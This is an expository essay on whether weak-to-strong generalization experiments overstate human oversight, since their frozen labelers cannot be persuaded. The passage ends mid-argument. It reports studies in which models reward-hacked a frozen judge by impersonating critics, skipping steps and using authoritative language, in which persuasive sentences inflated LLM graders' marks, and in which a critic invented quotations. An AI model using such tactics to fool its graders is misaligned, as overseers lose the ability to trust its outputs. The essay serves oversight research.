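# Persuadable human overseers and the frozen labelers that stand in for them

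## How weak-to-strong experiments replace human overseers with small models

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable AI model trained on a less capable model's labels can become more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because they expected that humans may have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. In the experiment, a small language model stands in for the human overseer (the person or model whose verdicts train or check an AI system), and a large model for the system that has become more capable than its overseer.

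The small model writes all its labels before the large model starts to train, and nobody revises them afterwards, so the large model's answers cannot affect them. Human raters have to read an AI system's answers before rating them, and a well-made argument can persuade them to accept a wrong one. If this would make human supervisors do worse than the small models, the published results overstate how well human oversight would work.

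### Why human ratings may stop working

The human procedure that these experiments imitate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the usual pipeline. A language model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the last stage the language model trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard assumption is that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

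$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. The score measures what raters prefer, so correctness affects the score only to the extent that raters can recognize it.

Human overseers can judge the results of many tasks they could not do themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that a person who could never make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it did one. But they also expect tasks where the overseer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after an explanation, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Raters could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model describes it honestly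 or whether it is safe to run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, write that RLHF raters who cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones will train models merely to sound truthful.

In 2023 there was no obvious way to study by experiment how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Earlier work either kept to theory and toy problems or had people supervise existing models, whose work they could mostly still check. The OpenAI team kept the gap in ability but had a small model supervise a stronger one, so that the researchers still knew the right answers and could score the result. The design works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, and experiments run quickly because it needs no human raters. Leaving out the raters also leaves out their openness to argument.

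### The procedure, step by step

The experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family that shared a general design and had been trained only to predict text. They varied in size, with training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. The models were given three kinds of task. These were yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language datasets on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects; chess puzzles that required the best next move; and predictions on the comparison data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

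1. Split the examples in half, keeping related questions together. Fine-tune a small model (that is, train it further on this one task) on the first half, with the true answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor answer the second half, which it has not seen. Its predictions are the weak labels. They are probabilities, so a label might read "80% likely to be correct".
3. Fine-tune a large model on the second half, using the weak labels in place of the true answers. This model is the strong student.
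4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model with true answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the supervision is perfect.

All three models then take the same test, on examples with known answers.

The weak supervisor has finished labeling by step 3. The rest of this discussion calls it a frozen labeler, meaning a weak supervisor that produces every label before the student trains and never revises one. On the language tasks, the team replaced the student's text-generating layer with a two-output classifier, so the student returns a probability without giving reasons. The variant closest to a chain of teachers, called bootstrapping in the paper, keeps the same order. A small model labels chess puzzles for a medium one, which then labels fresh puzzles for a larger one, and each set of labels is complete before the next model trains on it.

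A student that copied its supervisor's labels perfectly would also copy the mistakes and end up exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hypothesized that a student could do better because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of the task, which the weak labels only have to elicit. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this hypothesis. It tracked how well students outperform their supervisors across hundreds of saved stages of language-model training, and found that the effect emerges through a distinct transition during pretraining.

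### Performance gap recovered

The headline number in this literature is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, write it as an equation, which in plain terms is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor accuracy}}.$$

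Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points over the supervisor, so PGR is 0.5. The student makes 10 fewer mistakes per hundred questions than the supervisor, and with better labels it would have made 20 fewer.

A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as true answers, and a PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. The PGR is negative if the student did worse. Jeon and colleagues had a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs label images outside its experience, which had 19 kinds of corruption, and in 11 of the 19 cases the student finished below the supervisor. The PGR doesn't measure absolute accuracy, since a student at 60% and a student at 95% can both have a PGR of 0.5. A worse supervisor can raise or lower the PGR, because the supervisor's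 accuracy is in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Recovery rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

A change to the training objective did much better. The student normally trains to match the weak label $f_w(x)$. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current prediction $f(x)$ rounded to a firm yes or no, written $\hat f(x)$:

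$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far a prediction lies from its target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, the objective mostly rewards the student for keeping its own answer, even when the weak label disagrees. On the language tasks, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and this is the figure people usually quote. When supervisor and student were close in size, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. The team's version also sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but would be hard to apply to open-ended ones.

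Students did less well on the other tasks. On chess, they recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors and could recover more than 40% only when the two models were close in size. Larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language tasks they recovered more. On reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the answers, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

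Results were weakest on reward modeling, which matters most because it is the task closest to real oversight. The experiment was also an incomplete test of RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured how well the student predicted human preferences, but did not train another model to score highly against it. That training is the stage in which a model begins to produce text because the text earns good verdicts. They concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

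By 2026 the scores had risen a long way, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude then reached 0.97 in five days, with unlimited attempts against the test score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks it was not developed on. However, a trial at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, brought no statistically significant gain. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) came close to the results of training on true labels by discarding weak labels that a trained filter rated unreliable. Their "recovery" score measures progress from the untrained student, so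 it is not comparable with PGR.

Some newer variants let text pass between the two models. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods, one of which trains the strong student to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model instead criticizes the strong model's first answer, and the strong model then trains to do as well without the critique as it could with it. In both, the weak model reads something that the strong one wrote. However, the results that made weak-to-strong experiments well known came from frozen labelers.

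### The differences that the authors named

Burns and colleagues were open about the ways in which their set-up departs from humans supervising superhuman models, and they name two main ones.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two differences between its experiments and the future problem of humans supervising superhuman models, and warns that either could make its results look better than they should. The first is imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. They might therefore learn to give the verdict a human would give, errors included, whereas the large models in the experiments were rather bad at copying the mistakes of small ones. The second is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text very likely included questions like the ones in the test, with human answers. Superhuman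 knowledge would not appear in the training text this way, so it might be harder to draw out.

An appendix to "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a partial check for leakage. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labeled photographs for a student built on DINO, a vision model pretrained without human labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So, at least for classifying photographs, the student's improvement over its labeler does not depend entirely on having seen human answers beforehand.

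Persuasion is not on the list, and the appendices do not add it. One appendix, on the assumptions behind the team's wider plan, includes the assumption that the pretrained model will not have long-term goals and so will not try to deceive anyone. That concerns whether a student would try to mislead its supervisor, not whether the supervisor would believe it. Another appendix tests artificial labels that are wrong on the longest questions, for example, or wrong at random, but these labels are also complete before training starts. The main text comes closest when it notes that humans may make different types of error from small models, which could include errors caused by a misleading argument. The paper also describes methods in which the supervisor interacts with the strong model as complementary to its own. This is a reasonable limit for a study of generalization, and the team asks others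 to look for further differences, but evidence about persuadable overseers has to come from elsewhere.

### Debate and consultancy

Much of that evidence comes from two set-ups in which the overseer hears arguments before deciding. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed as a way to train AI systems, two advisors each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in a given setting.

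In consultancy, a single advisor argues to a judge without an opponent. The advisor is assigned the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, and the judge can ask questions and decides when to stop. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both consultancy and RLHF, one person must judge with help from a single source that knows more and may not be reliable. The consultant argues for a falsehood half the time because the experimenters assigned it, while a model trained with RLHF may come to do so without anyone asking it to.

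## Which kinds of influence a frozen labeler is protected from

A judge in a debate or a consultancy can reach a wrong verdict for reasons unrelated to the advisors' arguments, such as the question being too hard. Frozen labelers make that kind of mistake constantly, and weak-to-strong experiments are designed to study what a student does with such mistakes. A frozen labeler is protected from a few specific causes of error, which arise only when an overseer reads what the trained model has written.

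### Four ways a verdict can go wrong

Suppose an AI model hands an overseer a worked solution to a geometry problem. The solution ends in the answer 12, the right answer is 14, and the overseer accepts it. This is a false acceptance, meaning a verdict that a wrong answer is right. It could have come about in any of four ways:

- The overseer made a plain mistake. The problem was too hard to check, and the overseer would have accepted a bare "12" as well.
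- The solution misled the overseer by its appearance. The overseer would have doubted a bare "12" but took long, tidy working for careful working.
- An argument changed the verdict in this one case. The overseer suspected the fourth step, the model defended the step with a bad explanation, and the overseer gave way.
- The overseer's standards had shifted. After hundreds of solutions that skipped the same step, the overseer had stopped asking for it, even in solutions by other authors.

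Each of these can be detected with a different check. An overseer who makes a plain mistake will also accept the answer on its own. A misleading appearance stops working when the solution is rewritten in plain words, and an argument stops working when it is deleted. Detecting a shift in standards requires having the overseer grade old solutions again and checking whether the marks have changed.

The same routes can lead an overseer to reject a right answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false acceptances do more harm in training. A false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer.

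### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing an overseer's verdict by giving reasons or evidence, whether the new verdict is right or wrong. Manipulation means changing it by bypassing or misleading the overseer's reasoning. AI research often calls both persuasion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as influencing beliefs, attitudes or behavior through communication, which includes flattery and lies as well as proofs. The two narrower definitions leave out intention because training can reward misleading text whether or not the model aims to mislead, and the overseer's verdict is equally wrong in both cases.

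A sound argument that corrects a judge is a borderline case for the definitions, because it is persuasion but does only good. Elasky and colleagues describe one such case, in which a small model judged a faulty program for a problem about constructing trees. With only the program to go on, the judge traced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted it. When a critic pointed out that the program failed to reject inputs for which no tree exists, the judge wrote its own test case, saw the program fail and rejected it. An overseer closed to all argument would have kept the wrong verdict. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, similarly say that a court judge is a bad one if they never change position after a compelling argument or always side with the latest or most eloquent speaker.

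A selective but true defense can be either one-sided persuasion or manipulation, depending on what the overseer infers from it. For example, a model might submit a program and list three inputs on which it works, but leave out a fourth on which it fails. Every statement is true and is some evidence that the program is correct. If the overseer knows that an advocate wrote the list, they will discount it and look for the missing input, so the defense is one-sided persuasion. If they take the list for a complete check, the selection has misled their reasoning, so the defense is manipulation. Model judges are prone to this mistake. On the programming tasks that Elasky and colleagues used, in 35% to 70% of false acceptances the judge had run only the test cases that a participant had put in the transcript.

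Length and jargon are not evidence that an answer is right, so an overseer whose verdict rests on them has been manipulated, whether or not anyone intended it. But a proof may be longer because it covers more cases, and then the overseer is right to prefer it. One way to check whether length itself influenced the verdict is to add words without adding content and see whether the verdict changes.

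Whether an appeal to authority is manipulation also depends on facts outside the text. Hwang and colleagues attached sentences to wrong solutions, including a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the work. That claim would be decent evidence if it were true, but no expert had validated the work, so it is manipulation. A judge that sees only the transcript cannot tell the difference.

A misleading appearance is therefore a form of manipulation, while a plain mistake involves neither manipulation nor persuasion. An argument that changes one verdict can manipulate or persuade, and a lasting shift in standards can result from either.

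### What "frozen" covers

The word "frozen" bundles together three properties that need not occur together.

The labels are complete before the student exists, so nothing that it learns can change them.

The labeler also reads nothing that the student wrote. In most weak-to-strong experiments it reads only questions from a dataset. The reward-modeling task is a partial exception, because the small model compared pairs of responses from an AI assistant, and a polished response could have misled it. But the student had not written those responses, and no model had been trained to earn that labeler's approval, since Burns and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement-learning stage.

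Finally, the labeler's weights do not change between cases, so it treats the thousandth example as it would have if that example had come first.

Other set-ups have only some of these properties. A labeler could finish all its work in advance and still read drafts by the untrained large model. The drafts might mislead the labeler, but the student could not learn what misleads it and do more of that. A frozen judge, a model with fixed weights that reads and grades what the trained model writes, has only the last of the three properties.

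| How the verdict goes wrong | Labels complete before the student exists | Labeler reads nothing the student wrote | Weights do not change between cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Misleading appearance | Blocks tricks learned in training | Blocks it | No protection |
| Argument that changes one verdict | Blocks tricks learned in training | Blocks it | No protection |
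| Lasting shift in standards | Blocks shifts during training | Blocks shifts that the student causes | Blocks it, if every case starts a fresh conversation |

Most of a frozen labeler's protection comes from not reading. Its fixed weights protect against the influence in only one row of the table, and that protection can fail if the model keeps earlier cases in its context, where they can affect how it labels later ones.

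Nothing in the first two columns requires the labeler to be a machine. A person who labels a dataset alone, before training begins and without seeing any output from the student, has the same protection as a small model. Burns and colleagues suggest in a footnote that future experiments could take their weak labels from third-grade children. An eight-year-old would presumably be easy to persuade, but a student that never meets the child or learns how the child reacts has no way to do it. So replacing the small models with people who label in advance would not by itself add persuasion to these experiments, because the overseer and the student would still have no contact.

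### Judges with fixed weights that read persuasive text

In the opposite arrangement, the judge's weights are still fixed, but it reads the text it is judging. Hwang and colleagues tested 14 language models as graders of mathematics solutions. They took up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. People checked that each solution had a traceable line of reasoning. The models scored every solution from 0 to 5, once as written and once with a persuasive sentence added. The mathematics was identical in both versions, so any change in the score came from the added sentence.

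The sentences used seven techniques. Some flattered the grader, asked for pity, or stressed the effort behind the solution. Others claimed that an expert or 93% of people agreed, or that the solution matched reasoning the grader had approved before. The last of these, an appeal to consistency, had the strongest effect. When it raised marks, the average increase was 3.55% across the four judges with full results in the main comparison. Nearly all of these techniques are manipulation, since the sentences contain no true information about whether the solution is right.

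All 14 judges gave inflated marks under some techniques, but the effects were small and did not always go the intended way. The largest effect of a single technique in the main comparison was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its average mark on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's marks rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. Claiming that most people agreed lowered its marks on all six benchmarks, by as much as 6.5%. The paper's average effect for each technique covers only the cases in which marks rose, so it overstates what an attacker should expect from a sentence chosen blindly.

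The same four judges gave the wrong solutions average scores between about 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 before anyone added persuasive sentences. Some of that may be fair credit for correct steps. Still, the judges' own mistakes and the ordinary look of a worked solution seem to have reduced their accuracy more than the added sentences did, and neither requires anyone to persuade the judge.

Attackers can raise marks further by combining appeals. Pairing the appeal to consistency with an appeal to the judge's identity as a logical model raised one judge's marks by 6% to 11%. Telling that judge to ignore attempts at persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the judge often included the persuasive sentence in its justification. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway.

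### A model trained against a frozen judge

The researchers wrote those sentences in advance and did not tailor them to any judge, but training can tailor a model's output to the judge that grades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with its solutions graded by a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weak overseer was supervising a stronger model, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Unlike in those experiments, the overseer read the student's work.

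The judge saw each solution but not the private reasoning behind it, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The share of favorable votes became the model's reward, $r$. The researchers had an answer key, which they kept out of the training and used to track how good the judge's verdicts were. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

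Here $a$ counts the right answers the judge accepted, $b$ the wrong answers it accepted, $c$ the right answers it rejected, and $d$ the wrong answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

When the judge was the only grader, the model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC kept dropping. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing the task it was meant to measure. The model learned to insert commentary in its solutions as if it were the judge or an opposing critic. About 90% of solutions contained this impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed.

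The judge's reviews also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and it began repeating the model's steps and accepting unjustified claims. Its weights stayed the same throughout, so it would presumably still have graded the early solutions as carefully as before. The reviews got worse because the solutions had changed. A frozen judge can therefore seem to have shifted lastingly when it hasn't. The effect on the model in training is much the same as if the judge had shifted, since the model keeps producing the kind of text that gets a lenient review.

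Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model wrote a solution and, in a separate turn, a short critique of it for the judge to read. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critique earned $1-r$. With the critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%.

| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
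|---|---|
| Frozen judge alone | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge that also read a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic thus recovered about 45% of the distance between the judge alone and the answer key. The PGR in the weak-to-strong experiments is measured from the overseer's own accuracy instead. Starting from the judge's 66.7%, the PGR at the peak is roughly 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 with the critic. So the student temporarily rose well above the judge's own level, even though it could exploit the judge. But locating the peak required an answer key. Developers who rely on a judge because they have no key could not tell when to stop, and with the judge alone they would probably train past the best point.

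The size of the critic's effect is uncertain. The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower and spent about half of each batch on critiques, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploitation. The 77.3% figure comes from a single run.

The critic was no more honest than the solver. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge mistook length for strength. The researchers then penalized critiques over a set limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. This kept the contest balanced, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated again. By the end of training, prompts that told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions made no difference. It still nitpicked, because it was rewarded only when the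 solution was rejected. Kenton and colleagues expect a model trained in debate to exploit its judge unless some such restriction prevents it. The limits can also hinder valid critiques, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words, the model trained without a critic exploited it faster. The critic also behaved worse. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge readily accepted both. Giving the solver a turn to reply undid much of the damage, and accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and critic.

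In one further experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although another version, trained to say whether a solution was right, learned to do so accurately. So the critic could learn to recognize the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. A judge can evidently be both easy to exploit and hard to correct. In a second, preliminary experiment, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, much as people rate answers in RLHF. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that graded solutions one at a time.

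The model's knowledge of the judge also carried over to new problems better than its mathematics did. Rewards on training and held-out problems stayed close when the judge assigned them, but diverged when they were based on the answer key. This is probably because mathematical skills tend to suit particular problems, while the judge has the same weak spots on every problem, so a phrase that raises its score in algebra is likely to work in geometry too.

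All of this evidence concerns final answers in mathematics, with a judge and a model from the same family. Kenton and colleagues warn that a person overseeing a much more capable system may fail in quite different ways. Still, freezing the judge's weights did not stop the model from learning what the judge would accept.

### How a one-sided defense changes the errors

Arguments can mislead a frozen judge even when no model has trained against it. Elasky and colleagues had stronger models answer programming problems and abstract puzzles, and had weaker models judge whether the answers were right. The judge saw either the answer alone, the answer with the answering model's defense, or the answer with both a defense and a critic's objections. The answering model always defended its own answer, so it was never told to lie. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether removing the defense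 changes the verdict, which is the check for argument described earlier.

The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 119 of them and got about 47 wrong, with Opus 4.5 as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 120, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rates that the paper reports correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

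| Judge | What it read | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Answer only | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Opus 4.5 | Answer and defense | 33 | 3 | 36 |
| Opus 4.5 | Both sides | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer only | 16 | 13 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer and defense | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Both sides | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Reading a defense of an answer made both judges more accurate overall, but it also made them accept more wrong answers, which is the kind of error that does the most harm in training. Opus 4.5 accepted about 40% of wrong answers without a defense and about 70% with one. It made fewer errors in total only because the defenses also stopped it from rejecting right answers it had failed to understand. Accuracy alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether one-sided argument helps.

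In at least 89% of the false acceptances on these puzzles, the judge adopted the rule that the answering model proposed and checked the answer against it, without asking whether the rule itself was right. (An AI reviewer sorted the transcripts, and no person has yet checked its labels, so this figure is rough.) The pattern did not involve flattery or impersonation. It resembles the selective defense discussed above, which can mislead an overseer without making any false statement about the checks it reports.

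The pattern did not hold in programming, where a one-sided defense raised the rate of false acceptance for two pairs of models and lowered it for one, by about two percentage points at most. Adding a critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points on both puzzle pairings and one programming pairing, but did not help on the other two programming pairings. In those two, the judges tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. One judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a one-sided defense, but in only 31% when there was also a critic.

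### Whether model judges change their minds as people do

If model judges were persuaded by the same arguments as people, researchers could replace the frozen labeler with a judge that reads the arguments and get a fair picture of a human overseer. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then played the poster and said whether each reply had changed "their" view.

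The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed considerably more with one another than with people.

They also erred in opposite directions. GLM-4.7 mostly resisted replies that had changed a person's mind, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had not. Changing the prompt reversed Gemini's tendency. When Gemini played the poster, 38% of its judgments wrongly reported a change of mind and 8% missed a real one. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, the figures were 9% and 38%. All eight models became more resistant as observers. How persuadable a model judge appears therefore depends partly on how the experimenter words the task, even though the weights stay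 the same.

Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. But people were more open to replies that brought in new material, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Appeals to experience or authority, when combined with other kinds of argument, worked better on models than on people. Purely emotional replies, only about 1% of the total, persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. A test with model judges might therefore exaggerate the danger from claimed expertise and understate the danger from emotional appeals.

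The low agreement is less serious than it looks, because each label records whether one particular person was persuaded, and someone else with the same opinion might have reacted differently. The questions were also mostly matters of opinion, with no correct answers to check against. The study measures whether models change their views when people do, which is little evidence of whether either group's views become more accurate.

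The legal study also has no answer key, but it includes a comparison between two people. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judges, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, decided the cases. On average, each advocate argued for either side equally often, so a judge that decided only on the merits should have let each advocate win about half the time, but no judge did. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of cases. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

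A judge may look steady by this measure only because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. This was true of GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. It was among the judges least affected by the quality of the advocates, but it dropped its original verdict in about 80% of trials when given an argument for only one side. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did so in fewer than 20% of trials. The Claude models changed their verdicts far more often when the conversation also contained their own earlier verdict. For one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 11% to 55%, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

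They also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest of the four advocates, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs of arguments, compared with about 90 expected by chance. A model judge that matched one of them perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the other on 80 pairs.

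## The argument that the results are too optimistic

The argument that weak-to-strong results overstate the value of human supervision has five premises, which combine a fact about the experiments with several claims about people and training.

1. The labels in published experiments do not depend on anything the student says.
2. People who oversee stronger models will judge outputs and explanations that those models wrote.
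3. Reading this material leads people to give additional wrong verdicts, most of them false acceptances.
4. The student learns these additional errors at least as readily as it learns ordinary ones.
5. Nothing else about live oversight, in which people read a model's work and respond to it, makes up for them.

Conclusion: the measured results overstate what human supervision would achieve.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but parts of it have appeared elsewhere. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that humans "are actually different from small models", which makes the experiments an analogy and not a proof. Leike did not say which differences matter. A commenter on Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 post, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, comes closer to the argument by imagining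 a student that knows its teacher will prefer one of two answers because that answer contains skillful flattery. The commenter is hopeful that a student that can tell what the teacher wants from what merely persuades the teacher could leave the flattery out, whereas reinforcement learning would reward it. The commenter therefore accepts that flattery can sway an overseer, but doubts that the student has to learn the resulting error.

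Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, that a strong student may behave well on matters its weak supervisor understands and badly on everything else. This could happen with a frozen labeler too, since the supervisor doesn't have to read anything the student wrote for the pattern to arise.

### Two meanings of "optimistic"

Saying that the results are too optimistic could mean that a student trained by people would be less accurate than the experiments suggest, or that it would have a lower PGR. These claims differ because PGR uses the supervisor's own accuracy as its baseline, and persuasion lowers that accuracy too.

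Take the earlier example, with a supervisor at 70%, a student at 80%, a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 0.5. Suppose that persuasive text brings the supervisor down to 60%. The ceiling stays where it was, because the ceiling model trains on true answers. The PGR now depends on how far the student falls:

| Student's new accuracy | Points lost by the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 5 | 0.50 |
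| 70% | 10 | 0.33 |
| 65% | 15 | 0.17 |

The student does worse in every row, yet at 77% its PGR goes up. A researcher who looked only at the PGR would conclude that persuadable supervisors are slightly better teachers.

The break-even point follows from the definition. If $w$, $s$ and $c$ are the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, and $P$ is the PGR, then

$$s = (1-P)\,w + P\,c.$$

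If the supervisor loses 10 points, a student with a PGR of $P$ has to lose $10(1-P)$ points for the PGR to stay the same. That is 5 points at a PGR of 0.5, 2 points at 0.8 (roughly the best median result on the language tasks), and 9 points at 0.1 (the usual result on reward modeling). A smaller loss by the student is therefore enough to lower a high PGR. In this example, a 5-point loss would lower a PGR of 0.8 to 0.7 but leave a PGR of 0.5 unchanged.

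This affects what follows from the fourth premise. In the original example, the supervisor makes 20 more mistakes per hundred questions than the ceiling model, and the student makes 10 more, so about half of the supervisor's excess errors carry over. If errors caused by persuasion carry over at the same rate, the student's accuracy falls to 75% and the PGR stays the same. The premise's wording, "at least as readily", therefore supports the claim that the student becomes less accurate, but not the claim that the PGR falls. For the PGR to fall, the student would have to learn the persuaded errors more readily than ordinary ones. To fall to 65%, it would have to lose more accuracy than its supervisor did. This could happen if, for example, the student learns from a few misled verdicts that confident wording marks a right answer, then applies that rule to questions the supervisor would have judged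 correctly.

The two kinds of optimism also have different remedies. Suppose a developer wants to forecast how a student will do under human supervision. The developer tests the overseers alone, finds them 70% accurate, applies a published PGR of 0.5 and forecasts 80%. If the overseers then drop to 60% on the job and the PGR stays at 0.5, the student reaches 75%, so the forecast is 5 points too high even though the published PGR was right. The developer could have avoided this mistake by testing the overseers under working conditions. If the PGR itself falls, that test is not enough, and somebody has to train a student on the verdicts of people who have read persuasive text.

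A student's accuracy matters more than its PGR to anyone deciding whether to rely on it, because accuracy determines how many wrong answers get through. The argument also casts doubt only on the encouraging results. Burns and colleagues took the poor results on reward modeling as a sign that plain RLHF will scale poorly, and Leike repeated the point in the 2024 talk. That warning is stronger if human overseers would do worse than the small models did.

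### Whether published labels depend on the student

The first premise is true of the best-known results if it refers only to the supervisor's verdicts, not to everything the student trains on.

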